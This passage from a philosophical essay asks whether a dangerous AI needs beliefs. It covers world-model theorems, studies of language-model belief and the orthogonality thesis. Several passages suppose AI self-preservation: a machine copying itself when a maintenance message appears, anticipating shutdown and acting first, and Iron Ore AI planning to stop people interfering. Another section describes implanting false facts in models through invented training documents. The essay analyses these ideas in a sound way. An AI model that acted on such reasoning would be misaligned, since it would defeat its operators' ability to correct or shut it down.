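Several of the assumptions matter for a machine that might come into conflict with people. An agent need not have learned about rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.01, the error bound for an agent with 101 sub-goals and δ at 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability. So a machine could be excellent at its ordinary work without containing any information that its operators occasionally cut the power.

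The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other also excludes permanent shutdown, since a machine that is off for good cannot reach any other state. And fixed probabilities describe people poorly, because people change their behaviour once they notice what a machine is doing.

Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and cannot see everything. He requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that chose between two goals by tossing a coin would do at least half as well as possible, and we could learn nothing from its choices. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, prove a similar result for agents with partial information,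 if we can reset their world and question them repeatedly.

Cifuentes acknowledges that his result is odd. Unlike a machine that foresees an obstacle and plans around it, the agent in his proof cannot see its surroundings and reasons only before its first move, when it calculates which goal is more likely to come true. It then wanders at random until the required events happen, and it may achieve its goal without knowing it. He adds that the result might fail if the agent were penalized for being slow.

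*World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that agents competent at every goal are generally impossible in a world much larger than they are. It proposes testing an agent on a small set of goals and certifying only the parts of the world model that those goals require. On this approach, we can infer that an agent good at managing servers has a model of servers, but not that it has a model of the people who own them.

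### The good regulator theorem

People often cite an older theorem for the same conclusion. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) studied regulators, which keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. One of their examples is a hunter who must vary his aim to get the same result each time, because a pheasant may come from any angle and in any wind. They measured success by how little the outcome varies, and proved that the simplest of the most successful regulators always responds to a given state of the system with the same action.

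Conant and Ashby's theorem shows much less than their paper's title suggests. Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator that merely copied its input would count as a model, and that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system. Richens and colleagues add that a regulator that did the same thing in every state would also count. Thobani (2024) concludes in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that, because the definition is so permissive, the theorem is no evidence that agents need internal models. Conant and Ashby admitted that some equally successful regulators are not models, although they called these unnecessarily complex.

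Wentworth also describes conditions in which a regulator would need a model. For example, a night nurse might observe a patient and have to leave the shortest note that will allow the day nurse to make the best decision, without knowing whether that decision will be about food, medicine or surgery. If two sets of observations would call for different decisions in any of these cases, the notes must differ. Otherwise, distinguishing them would make the note longer than necessary. Wentworth proves that, given a wide enough range of possible decisions, the note must encode exactly the credences about the patient that the observations support. A single machine is in the same position if it must store what it learns as compactly as possible before it knows what task it will face.

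*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the claim that every good regulator has a model, but changes what having a model means. It proves that an observer can interpret any system that regulates successfully as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. This resembles Dennett's intentional stance, and it applies even to a doorstop. But a doorstop has only one internal state, so the "belief" we attribute to it never changes. It has no belief-like states, unlike a detective, whose beliefs change with what he finds as he questions witnesses and rules out suspects.

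None of these models has to involve experience. A thermostat contains a model of the room's temperature in Conant and Ashby's sense, as *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) observes, but nobody concludes that it is conscious.

### Tables, reflexes and habits

A sceptic could still object that a machine might do everything these agents do without any belief-like states. The purest example is a lookup table that would list every possible history of observations and actions, with the best next action beside each. The machine would only have to find the row that matches its history so far.

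From the outside, this machine would look like a planner. Richens and colleagues' theorem concerns only choices, so it would apply to this machine, and the table would contain the information in a world model. But no single state inside the machine would stand for "the operators are planning a review". That fact would affect entries in a vast number of separate rows, and it is hard to call such a scattered pattern a belief. So competence does not strictly require belief-like states.

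Such a table could not be built in practice, though. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, where any action can lead to any state, there are 2 × 10¹⁹ possible histories of ten states with nine actions between them. The machine would need a row for each history, and a separate set of rows for each goal. Whoever filled in the rows would need a model of the world, and the table would have no row for an obstacle they had not foreseen.

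A machine that acts on reflexes is more realistic. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a robot can respond to what it senses instead of consulting an internal model. Virgo and colleagues note that artificial life researchers have since built many systems that perform tasks without any apparent model. This works well when a system can sense the information it needs at the moment it needs it.

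Correcting errors after they occur works less well for dangers that have not arrived yet. Conant and Ashby describe a centre in a cow's brain that generates heat only after the blood has cooled. Usually, though, the cow's skin detects the cold air, and its body responds before its blood cools at all. A machine that resisted shutdown would also have to act in advance, because it could not correct the error once it was off. Training could produce such a response as a reflex. For example, a system might copy itself elsewhere whenever a maintenance message appeared. That would be dangerous, but it would fail if the operators sent no message.

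Many AI systems learn by reward what to do in each kind of situation, without a separate component that predicts or plans. Engineers call these systems model-free, but they may still contain a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" has no settled meaning and that even a learned policy, a rule for choosing actions, can count as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently capable model-free agent must have learned a world model. They add that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes the model, not whether the agent uses it to plan or what the agent knows.

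Another gap between their theorem and belief-like states is that the model they recover is general knowledge, such as how often a door opens. A belief-like state may also have to track a particular fact that can change, such as whether this door is locked today. In the setting they study, the agent always sees the current state and the probabilities never change, so it has no such facts to discover.

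A related theorem that Richens and Everitt published in 2024 is closer to the problem of new obstacles. It shows that agents that keep succeeding when their environment changes must have learned a causal model, or a model of what causes what. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* gives the intuition. If an agent can still control an outcome while various things disturb its causes, it must have learned how those causes affect the outcome and what affects the causes. Richens and colleagues note that succeeding under such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged world.

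### Which dangers depend on belief-like states

A system doesn't need belief-like states to make a runaway error like Knight's, to have a harmful reflex, or to spread and use up what others need. People can usually stop such a system with a measure that its design or training didn't prepare it for, if they notice the problem in time. Knight took 45 minutes to stop its error, which was too long.

Self-copying programs are harder to stop. If the copies varied and people kept deleting the ones they detected, the survivors would be the ones that were hard to detect. The population could then get past a defence even though no copy represented it. But most copies would fail, and each failure would give people a chance to notice.

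A system that gets past an unfamiliar obstacle at the first attempt has to predict what the obstacle will do and compare its options before trying any of them. Unless it is very lucky or uses a lookup table, which would be too large to build, it needs belief-like states to do this, as does any system that judges whether something is a threat. A machine without belief-like states could still harm people, but it could not work out that they were about to switch it off and act before they did.

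## Do today's AI systems have beliefs in the sense that matters?

Today's language models write about beliefs so fluently that it is hard to tell whether they have belief-like states. A chatbot that writes "I think this patient is ill" may only be continuing a pattern from millions of human documents. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting what a model says about its own beliefs. Some check whether a model's answers and decisions fit together as a believer's would, and others examine its internal states.

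### Belief as successful prediction

The first approach draws on a philosophical theory called interpretationism. It holds that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's 2025 summary of the theory. Dennett's intentional stance is its best-known version.

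Nobody is perfectly rational, so the theory can't require perfect predictions. How good they have to be is left to our judgement.

DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that the theory ascribes mental states to AI systems too freely. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids this dispute by crediting language models with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which need not be actual beliefs and desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, replies that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual one. That may well be necessary for working out what we owe such a system, but not for predicting what it will do.

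### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin, an economist, and Wilder, a computer scientist, designed an experiment based on interpretationism. Suppose a model reads a patient's profile and puts the chance of chronic kidney disease at 15%. If it acts on that estimate, we should be able to predict whether it will recommend a screening test or accept a bet that the patient is ill. If its answers have no common source, we will learn little about the others from any one of them.

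The study tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read profiles of real patients from an American health survey and judged whether each had kidney disease. In the second, it read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which a few players secretly belong to a team that eliminates the others, and judged whether a given player was on that team. In the third, social science, it read descriptions of survey experiments and forecast which of two groups of participants would have the higher average result.

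For every case, the model answered 16 separate prompts. Three were about likelihood, and requested a number, a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or a choice among five ranges. The other 13 called for a decision. One of these was simply whether to screen the patient, or its equivalent in the other domains. The remaining 12 covered four levels of risk, each worded in three ways. At the 10% level, for example, the wordings were:

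- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%.
- Accept or decline a bet that wins nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient costs nine times as much as screening a healthy one.

An agent that maximises its expected score should switch from no to yes at the same credence in all three, because 9 × 0.1 equals 1 × 0.9.

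Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number, z, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. This assumption would be empty without some restriction. A number can have any number of digits, so one number could store 16 unrelated answers, much as a phone number stores an area code. They therefore required that a higher z always make a "yes" more likely. For yes-or-no decisions, their rule amounts to

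odds of "yes" = (odds of z / odds of τ)ᵝ

where τ is the credence at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β measures how sharply it switches. If τ is 0.10 (odds of 1 to 9), β is 2 and z is 0.25 (odds of 1 to 3), the ratio is 3 and its square is 9, so the model says yes with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If z is only 0.05, it says yes about 18% of the time.

The researchers fitted these curves on some of the cases and tested them on cases they had held back. They estimated z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions in two ways.

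The *concordance index* is the share of pairs, each with one "yes" and one "no" case, that the predictions put in the right order. For example, if the model recommended screening Ann but not Bob, the predictions order this pair correctly when they give Ann the higher chance of a "yes". Guessing scores about 0.5, and a perfect ordering scores 1.

*R-squared* measures how close the predictions come to the actual answers, compared with a baseline that always predicts the average answer to a question. If the baseline's squared errors add up to 100 and the predictions' squared errors add up to 20, R-squared is 80%. Predictions can have a perfect concordance index and a poor R-squared, for instance if every prediction is much too high.

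For the most capable models, concordance was between about 0.8 and 0.95 and R-squared between 60% and 90%. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores tended to rise with general ability. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one made almost no difference. For the best models, the probability the model stated when asked had over 90% of the predictive performance of all its other answers together.

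In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted their curves on two of the three wordings and predicted decisions under the third, and did the same with the three domains. The predictions remained accurate for the best models, with R-squared between about 0.6 and 0.8, but became much worse for weaker models. Weaker models also reacted to the wording. Many needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to say yes to an equivalent instruction, although Smolin and Wilder note that a person who disliked risk might do the same. The strongest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, largely treated the three wordings alike.

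Smolin and Wilder cite several reports of incoherence that weigh against these results. Pal and colleagues found in 2025 that models' stated confidence did not match their actions, and Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that models do not consistently follow Bayes' rule. Smolin and Wilder answer that human beliefs are also distorted when people state them as numbers or act on them. A model's answers should therefore be compared with the noisy but recognisable pattern that a believer's answers would form, and the best models come fairly close to it.

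### What a sceptic can accept

Smolin and Wilder tested only whether ascribing beliefs to a language model helps an observer predict what it will do. They say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. Someone who thinks that a belief must be conscious, or must involve a particular kind of internal state, could consider successful predictions irrelevant. Smolin and Wilder add that models may produce coherent behaviour in a very different way from humans.

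A sceptic could also object that something without beliefs can pass part of the test. Suppose a printed chart gives a patient's risk of kidney disease from age, weight and blood pressure, and a clerk compares that risk with whatever threshold he is given. One number per patient would predict his decisions almost perfectly, but nobody would say that the chart believes anything. The objection is fair for the kidney cases alone, but the chart is useless for Werewolf. The same language model produced coherent judgements from medical profiles, players' accusations and descriptions of experiments, and nobody had drawn up a chart for it.

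We also don't know how long a model keeps the hidden number. Every prompt told the model to reason before it answered, so it might estimate the risk, apply the threshold, and then start over at the next prompt. People also form estimates on the spot when asked about a subject they have never considered. But an agent that pursues a plan for a month has to keep track of its conclusions, and the experiment covered only one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions. Smolin and Wilder leave longer tasks to future work.

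Smolin and Wilder's experiment gives some evidence that strong models meet one condition of a stricter account of belief. *Understanding Artificial Agency*, by Dung, adopts this account from the philosophers Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak. On their account, a belief has some internal structure, such as parts that stand for objects and properties, and it changes in response to new evidence. It must also be separate enough from the system's motives to combine with different ones. A frog that snaps at every small dark shape may fail this last condition, because it may have a single state that means both "fly" and "snap". In the experiment, a strong model that put a patient's risk at 15% would tend to recommend screening when the prompt set the threshold at 10% and advise against it when the prompt set it at 20%, so it combined the same estimate with different aims.

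Another sceptical view compares language models to libraries. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss the idea that models, like photocopiers, pass on what people have written without creating new content. They defend it against the objection that models write new sentences, since even new text may inherit its meaning from human text. They find it harder to reconcile with cases in which a model seems to refer to something new. Smolin and Wilder's results raise a different difficulty, which is that a capable model apparently has a procedure for turning contradictory sources into one verdict about a particular patient, and a library has none.

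### What to look for inside a model

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes looking inside a language model for a marker that labels a claim as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model then uses in choosing its output. The paper argues that we have less useful behaviour to go on with models than with people, but much better access to what happens inside them. We can offer a person a dollar for a winning bet, but a model can't receive the dollar, and the offer may give it no incentive. We can, however, read and alter every number inside the model, while we have little access to a person's brain.

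Researchers look for such markers with *probes*. A probe is a small separate program that receives some of the numbers a model computes while processing a sentence, but not the sentence itself. It uses those numbers to estimate whether the model treats the sentence as true. This is like trying to tell from a brain scan whether someone believes what she has just read.

Probes can easily pick up the wrong thing. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were more than 80% accurate on simple facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences containing "not", accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they had trained the probes on some negated sentences, so the probes had found something other than truth.

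Herrmann and Levinstein therefore set four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The state should usually be right about things that the model had every opportunity to learn. Otherwise it couldn't help to explain why the model succeeds.
- **Coherence.** A model that gives a high probability to a claim should give a low one to its negation, and rewording the claim shouldn't matter. Researchers can check this without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.
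- **Uniformity.** The same marker should work for cities, numbers and job applicants.
- **Use.** The state must guide what the model does. If a probe can read a state that makes no difference to the output, the state is like a note that someone has left in a drawer.

Herrmann and Levinstein need all four conditions because many other properties correlate with truth. For example, a probe that detected whether most Westerners believe a statement could meet the first two conditions, accuracy and coherence, because those beliefs are accurate about well-known facts and reasonably coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether any existing model meets all four conditions, and said that if none does, describing models as having beliefs would probably not be very useful.

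The argument that a language model can't really know anything because it only predicts the next word confuses what training rewards with how the model earns the reward. Evolution favoured animals that left more offspring, and one result was animals that can tell where food is. Predicting the next word in a physics textbook may likewise be easier for a system that represents some physics.

### Giving a model a false belief

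If a state is really a belief, changing it should change much else. Someone who comes to think that the bridge is closed will leave home earlier, take another road and warn her passengers. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) looked for effects like these in *Believe It or Not* by implanting false facts in language models, such as that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F.

The researchers compared three ways to implant a false fact in a model, mainly using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The first was to state the false fact in the model's instructions. The second was to directly edit the part of the network thought to store the true fact. The third was to train the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the false fact were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

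The researchers first gave the models tasks to which the false fact was only indirectly relevant, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. The false fact affected the work of the models that had received instructions or read the documents, but direct editing mostly failed to have this effect.

They then challenged the models, either by telling a model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, or by having a second model argue with it for four turns. Models that had only received instructions often dropped the claim, while those trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. When the researchers had Qwen3-32B, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, examine its position at greater length, its adherence to the false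 facts did not consistently weaken.

Finally, the researchers examined the models' internal activations. A probe trained on ordinary general knowledge tended to classify the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. A second probe, trained specifically to detect implanted falsehoods in a smaller model, caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented but believable recent events.

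These results come close to meeting Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use, because changing what a model had learned about cakes changed the code it wrote. But they don't quite show that the condition is met, since training on 40,000 documents alters many parts of a model at once. The false fact might have affected the code and the budget by separate routes, rather than through a single state that influenced both.

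The belief was also much weaker when the false fact contradicted basic science. After training on documents that said gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. We would hesitate to say that a physics student who did this believed either version. It seems better to describe how deeply a model holds a claim than to look for a point at which the claim becomes a belief.

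I would not count stubbornness as straightforward evidence of belief, and here the two sets of conditions pull apart.

Slocum and colleagues treat standing firm in a debate as a sign of real belief, whereas Newen and Starzak require a believer to adjust to new evidence. In these debates, the model's opponent was right. But a baker who had read thousands of sources recommending 450°F probably wouldn't change their mind after four exchanges with a stranger. We can't tell from the debates whether the model was closed to evidence or had seen more evidence for its own position.

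### Losing track of who believes what

Some of the best-known contrary evidence comes from *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), in which Mirac Suzgun and colleagues gave 24 models 13,000 questions about what people know and believe. Suppose a user writes that she believes goldfish forget everything within seconds, then asks whether she believes it. The right answer is yes, even though goldfish remember for much longer. Models often got such questions wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.2% when the user's belief was true and 64.4% when it was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Newer models did far better when the false belief belonged to a third person, with 95% accuracy.

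This is a serious failure in a system that advises patients or lawyers, but it concerns how models represent other people's beliefs. A young child may not understand that her brother is wrong about where the biscuits are, yet still have her own belief about where they are. The failure suggests that the model's own information about goldfish is interfering with its answer about what the user believes. Developers also train chatbots to correct mistakes, which may explain why the models did worse with the user's own false beliefs than with a third person's. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

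### Whose beliefs are they?

*Role play with large language models* (2023), by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, raises a different doubt by suggesting that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. The paper's example is the game of twenty questions, in which a person chooses an object at the start and answers questions about it. If you ask a chatbot to reveal its object, then have it generate the reply again, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well. Apparently, it had never settled on one. On this view, a belief that a chatbot expresses belongs to the character, just as Hamlet, not the actor playing him, suspects his uncle.

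Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five separate times, then drew five probability estimates from each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed. So a model partly forms its estimate as it writes, as the role-play view would predict. But answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict answers that followed another, so something also carries over from the underlying model.

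The evidence from implanted facts is also mixed. A model only instructed to treat 450°F as correct behaves as if it were playing a part, and drops the claim when challenged. A model trained on the documents usually keeps the claim even when told to say what it actually believes. Chalmers attributes the beliefs to a virtual entity, somewhere between the character and the underlying model, that lasts as long as the memory of a conversation.

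The answer affects how long a belief might last and how many copies of a model would share it, but it matters less to whether the belief is dangerous. Shanahan and his co-authors themselves warned that a chatbot playing a character who wants to survive could do as much harm as a person under threat, if it had the means to act.

### Which senses of belief the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for belief in Dennett's sense, at least for the most capable models and for single decisions. It is good but less complete for the functional sense. Models have states that carry information, respond to what they read and affect what they do, but nobody has shown that one identifiable state does all three across every subject, which Herrmann and Levinstein would require.

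None of these experiments shows whether a system has conscious convictions. A system could pass them all without feeling anything, and a conscious one could fail because it was confused. The experiments also don't show that a model can believe *in* something. Even if a model defends 450°F against every argument, as a person of faith might, nothing in the experiment suggests that it has a stake in being right.

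Judging something to be a threat requires beliefs only in the functional sense, and Werewolf already calls for something similar. The model has to estimate, from what the players say, how likely one of them is to be secretly working to eliminate the others, and then decide whether to vote that player out. The players in these transcripts were other language models and the danger was part of a game, but the best models' votes followed from their estimates much as the votes of someone with beliefs would.

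## Would a reasoner that deals only in facts have any reason to compete with humans?

A machine could have accurate beliefs and still leave people alone. Some people find this reassuring because they expect a superintelligence to be purely rational and see nothing in the facts that would give it a reason to oppose us. Whether they are right depends on what a reasoner that "deals only in facts" lacks, which might be convictions that go beyond the evidence, emotions, or goals.

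Suppose a machine runs a cold store full of vaccines, and its goal is to keep them below 8°C. During a heatwave, the local grid cannot supply everyone who wants electricity.

Suppose the machine has no loyalties and no convictions that go beyond the evidence. It puts the chance of a power cut at 0.3 because the records support that figure. It still does better with electricity than without it, and so does a nearby hospital, so the two may compete for the same supply. Careful estimates help the machine compete, since one that trusted to luck might not reserve power until it was too late.

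Now suppose the AI has no emotions. It can't envy or resent the hospital, which removes some motives for hostility, but it also can't feel any pity that might have held it back. It can still pursue a goal without feeling anything. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, notes that we wouldn't normally say people have a "drive" to fill in their tax returns, even though doing so avoids trouble that could interfere with almost everything else they want.

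Only a machine without goals has no reason to compete. Such a machine might predict that the vaccines will spoil at four o'clock, but it would do nothing about it, because it has no goal that spoiled vaccines would interfere with. It would still use electricity, as any computer does, so it would compete with the hospital in a minimal sense. But it would have no reason to seek more power or to stop anyone from unplugging it.

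### Why facts alone move no one

The idea that a goal is something more than facts goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) quotes his best-known statement of it: "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions."

Geach's disgruntled servant shares the gardener's beliefs about the weather but wants the garden ruined. We could tell him more facts, such as that a family depends on the vegetables, but if he doesn't care about the family, learning this will not make him care. According to Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, Hume held that even an ethical belief cannot change a person's goals unless the person already has some other goal, such as to be ethical.

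Facts do change what people want in one way. A commenter on the Oxford University Press post pointed out that if you want a glass of gin and learn that it is petrol, you stop wanting to drink it. Hume can accept this, because the new fact redirected a desire you already had. You wanted that glass only because you thought it held gin, and your taste for gin hasn't changed.

### Can a machine learn to want something new?

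In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, the philosophers Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg apply Hume's argument to machines. They start from the difference in direction of fit between beliefs and desires. I can check my belief that it is raining by looking out of the window, but nothing I see there can show me that I should want rain. If I have planted beans, I might come to want rain, but only because I already wanted beans. Jebari and Lundborg conclude that an agent can acquire new beliefs by itself, through learning, but that a new desire must come from desires it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.

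They use "desire" in a sense that requires no feeling or consciousness, much like "goal" here. They call a desire *productive* to the extent that it can direct behaviour in a variety of situations. Hunger is productive because, combined with the belief that there is lettuce nearby, it gives a rabbit the more specific desire to eat the lettuce, and in another field it would produce a different desire.

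AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, has a much less productive desire, which is to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. It can derive from this a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but no desire that applies away from the board. According to Jebari and Lundborg, it doesn't even want to win chess matches. If it did, and knew enough about the world, it would try to talk people into playing against it.

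They argue that an unproductive desire can never give rise to a more productive one. AlphaZero could become a thousand times better at chess and still have no use for paperclips. They dispute Bostrom's suggestion that agent-like behaviour might "emerge spontaneously" when a system becomes powerful enough at searching for solutions. If they are right, a specialised system cannot become a general agent, which acts across many kinds of situation, just by getting smarter.

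This part of the argument is close to being true by definition. A desire counts as productive partly because of the further desires it can generate. If wanting to win chess matches led a machine to want money, every situation in which it pursued money would also count towards the productivity of its desire to win. So a derived desire could not be more productive than the desire it came from. The practical question is how productive a system's initial desires are, which can be hard to tell.

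Jebari and Lundborg consider the objection that a robot lawnmower, having learned that sticks jam its blades, might work out that it should remove the tree that drops them. They reply that we are too quick to credit such machines with broad aims. A robot vacuum cleaner seems to want a clean room, but it may only be following a rule such as "change direction after hitting something". The physicist Max Tegmark describes a computer game in which a character scores points by saving sheep and can be killed by a wolf. He says the computer playing the game acquires a desire to keep its character alive. Jebari and Lundborg say it has instead learned a sequence of moves that scores well, and would not avoid a different predator.

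We could test that claim by putting a different predator in the maze. If the character walked into its jaws, the claim would be right about this machine. If the character avoided every predator we invented, it would be hard to deny that it had something like a goal of survival.

Jebari and Lundborg also concede that if a machine wanted to make as many paperclips as possible and came to believe that people would try to stop it, it could form a new desire to eliminate the threat. This concession matters most for the dispute about hostility. The desire to make paperclips is very productive, because almost anything can help or hinder it. They describe a similar machine, Iron Ore AI, whose only desire is to produce pig iron. As it becomes more intelligent, it learns that there is ore under people's houses and that people resent being moved, so it starts to plan how to keep them from interfering.

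They think that only someone who wanted a general agent would be likely to build Iron Ore AI, though they leave the full case for that to others. They may well be right, but people do want general agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading AI companies as focused on building systems that pursue goals across almost all the tasks humans perform. An AI could therefore have a broad goal because engineers tried to give it one, even if no such goal would emerge from a chess program.

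### The orthogonality thesis, with and without Hume

Hume's opponents deny that facts and goals are so separate. The Oxford University Press post contrasts him with Immanuel Kant. According to the post, Kant's followers hold that some things are worth wanting and others are not, so rational beings who learn enough will end up wanting the same things. On this view, a superintelligence would find its values as it came to understand the world. The reader mentioned earlier also objected to the post's account of Kant.

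The opposing claim is Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis, that a mind's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A very intelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people will build or how easy it would be to give a machine the goal we want.

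Hume's theory would support the thesis by blocking one objection to it, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would acquire certain beliefs and that these beliefs would necessarily motivate it. But Bostrom writes that the thesis "does not presuppose" Hume, and he describes three ways it could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves:

- The machine might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever those beliefs motivated it to do.
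- It might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring those particular beliefs.
- It might be so alien that nothing in it played the role of a belief or a desire, and yet pursue a goal.

The last possibility bears on whether a dangerous machine needs beliefs, and it is harder to accept than the others. Richens and colleagues' work on world models suggests that a machine that can deal with unfamiliar obstacles almost certainly needs states that represent them. Those states might look nothing like human beliefs, but they would serve many of the same functions. Bostrom's argument requires only one of the three possibilities to be true.

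*General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any machine that had it. Setting such cases aside, he argues that anyone who rejects the thesis must believe there is some goal that no efficient machine could have, even if a highly motivated society spent a million years and vast resources trying to build it. This seems very unlikely, since people can already pursue almost any goal when they have a strong enough reason to.

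### Could a paperclip maker reason its way to ethics?

Petersen argues that a superintelligence might well become ethical anyway, and he tries to argue from premises that Bostrom accepts. His example is a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible. That goal leaves open whether staples count, and whether paperclips count if they are too small to hold paper or if nobody is left alive to use them. No programmer could settle every such question in advance, so the machine must learn what its goal is.

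This leads to a puzzle that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine has a reason to change its final goal, the standard behind that reason must already have been its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Yet people do seem to learn what they want. When Scrooge comes to value company more than money, we think he has improved, and it isn't very helpful to say that he always wanted something as vague as happiness.

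Petersen answers that a machine can make a vague goal more precise by making it cohere with everything else it wants and believes. For example, if it finds that its goal both requires and forbids tiny paperclips, it has to revise something. He thinks coherence is demanding enough to guide this process but too formal to count as a goal itself.

He then applies the idea of coherence across time. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines a woman, Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will care about the pain as much as anyone and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there. A coherent planner would avoid this conflict by treating its future selves as partners.

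It is unclear who those future selves are for software, because a program can be copied, split and rewritten. Petersen argues that the machine would find no sharp line between a later version of itself and a separate descendant that carries on its goal. It would also see that its designers gave it the goal of making paperclips for reasons of their own, and that they too had inherited aims from others. It would end up seeking a goal that was coherent with everyone's, and Petersen thinks this search is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

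The hardest step to accept is the one backwards in time, where Petersen needs the paperclip maker to treat its designers' intentions as a guide to its own goal. Wanting to be consistent with its own future plans doesn't seem to require that. A woman may know exactly why her parents sent her to law school, and even see that their aims made her who she is, and still decide to become a potter. Petersen also mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection to an earlier attempt to get ethics from coherence alone, which is that a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible seems quite conceivable.

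Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, because his argument needs several plausible claims to be true together. For example, if six independent claims each had an 82% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 30%. He also concedes that a machine with a simple, exactly specified goal would have nothing to learn, and that in this case "we would still be in serious trouble".

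Petersen's machine starts with a goal, however vague, which coherence then shapes. If he is right, the machine will probably end up with a goal we can live with, but he doesn't suggest that facts alone would give it any goal.

### Would a superintelligence question its own goal?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon offer a different objection, which Häggström (2021) sets out and answers in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Müller and Cannon reduce the usual argument for existential risk to two premises: superintelligent AI is realistic and would be beyond human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They say "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. A machine beyond human control would have to exceed us in every important domain, including ethical reasoning. The second premise, the orthogonality thesis, concerns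 only the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. A machine intelligent in the broader sense could ask whether its goal was worth pursuing. Dung explains in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that Müller and Cannon support this by pointing to humans, who can reconsider whether their goals are reasonable and morally defensible.

Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent machine that plays the board game Go. Defenders of the risk argument readily imagine it reasoning that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it should kill everyone to improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine clever enough to see the relevance of bank robbery to winning at Go wouldn't also see the relevance of reflecting on its goal.

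Häggström agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its goals. But it would need a standard for deciding whether another goal was better, and its only standard is its present goal. If an AI that aims to make paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead, it has to work out which choice will lead to more paperclips. It will nearly always decide to keep its present goal.

He allows some exceptions. For example, a more powerful machine might threaten to smash the paperclip maker and destroy every paperclip it finds, but offer to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip maker adopts conservation as its goal. The paperclip maker should accept, because changing its goal yields more paperclips. So a machine may change its final goal when doing so serves the old one.

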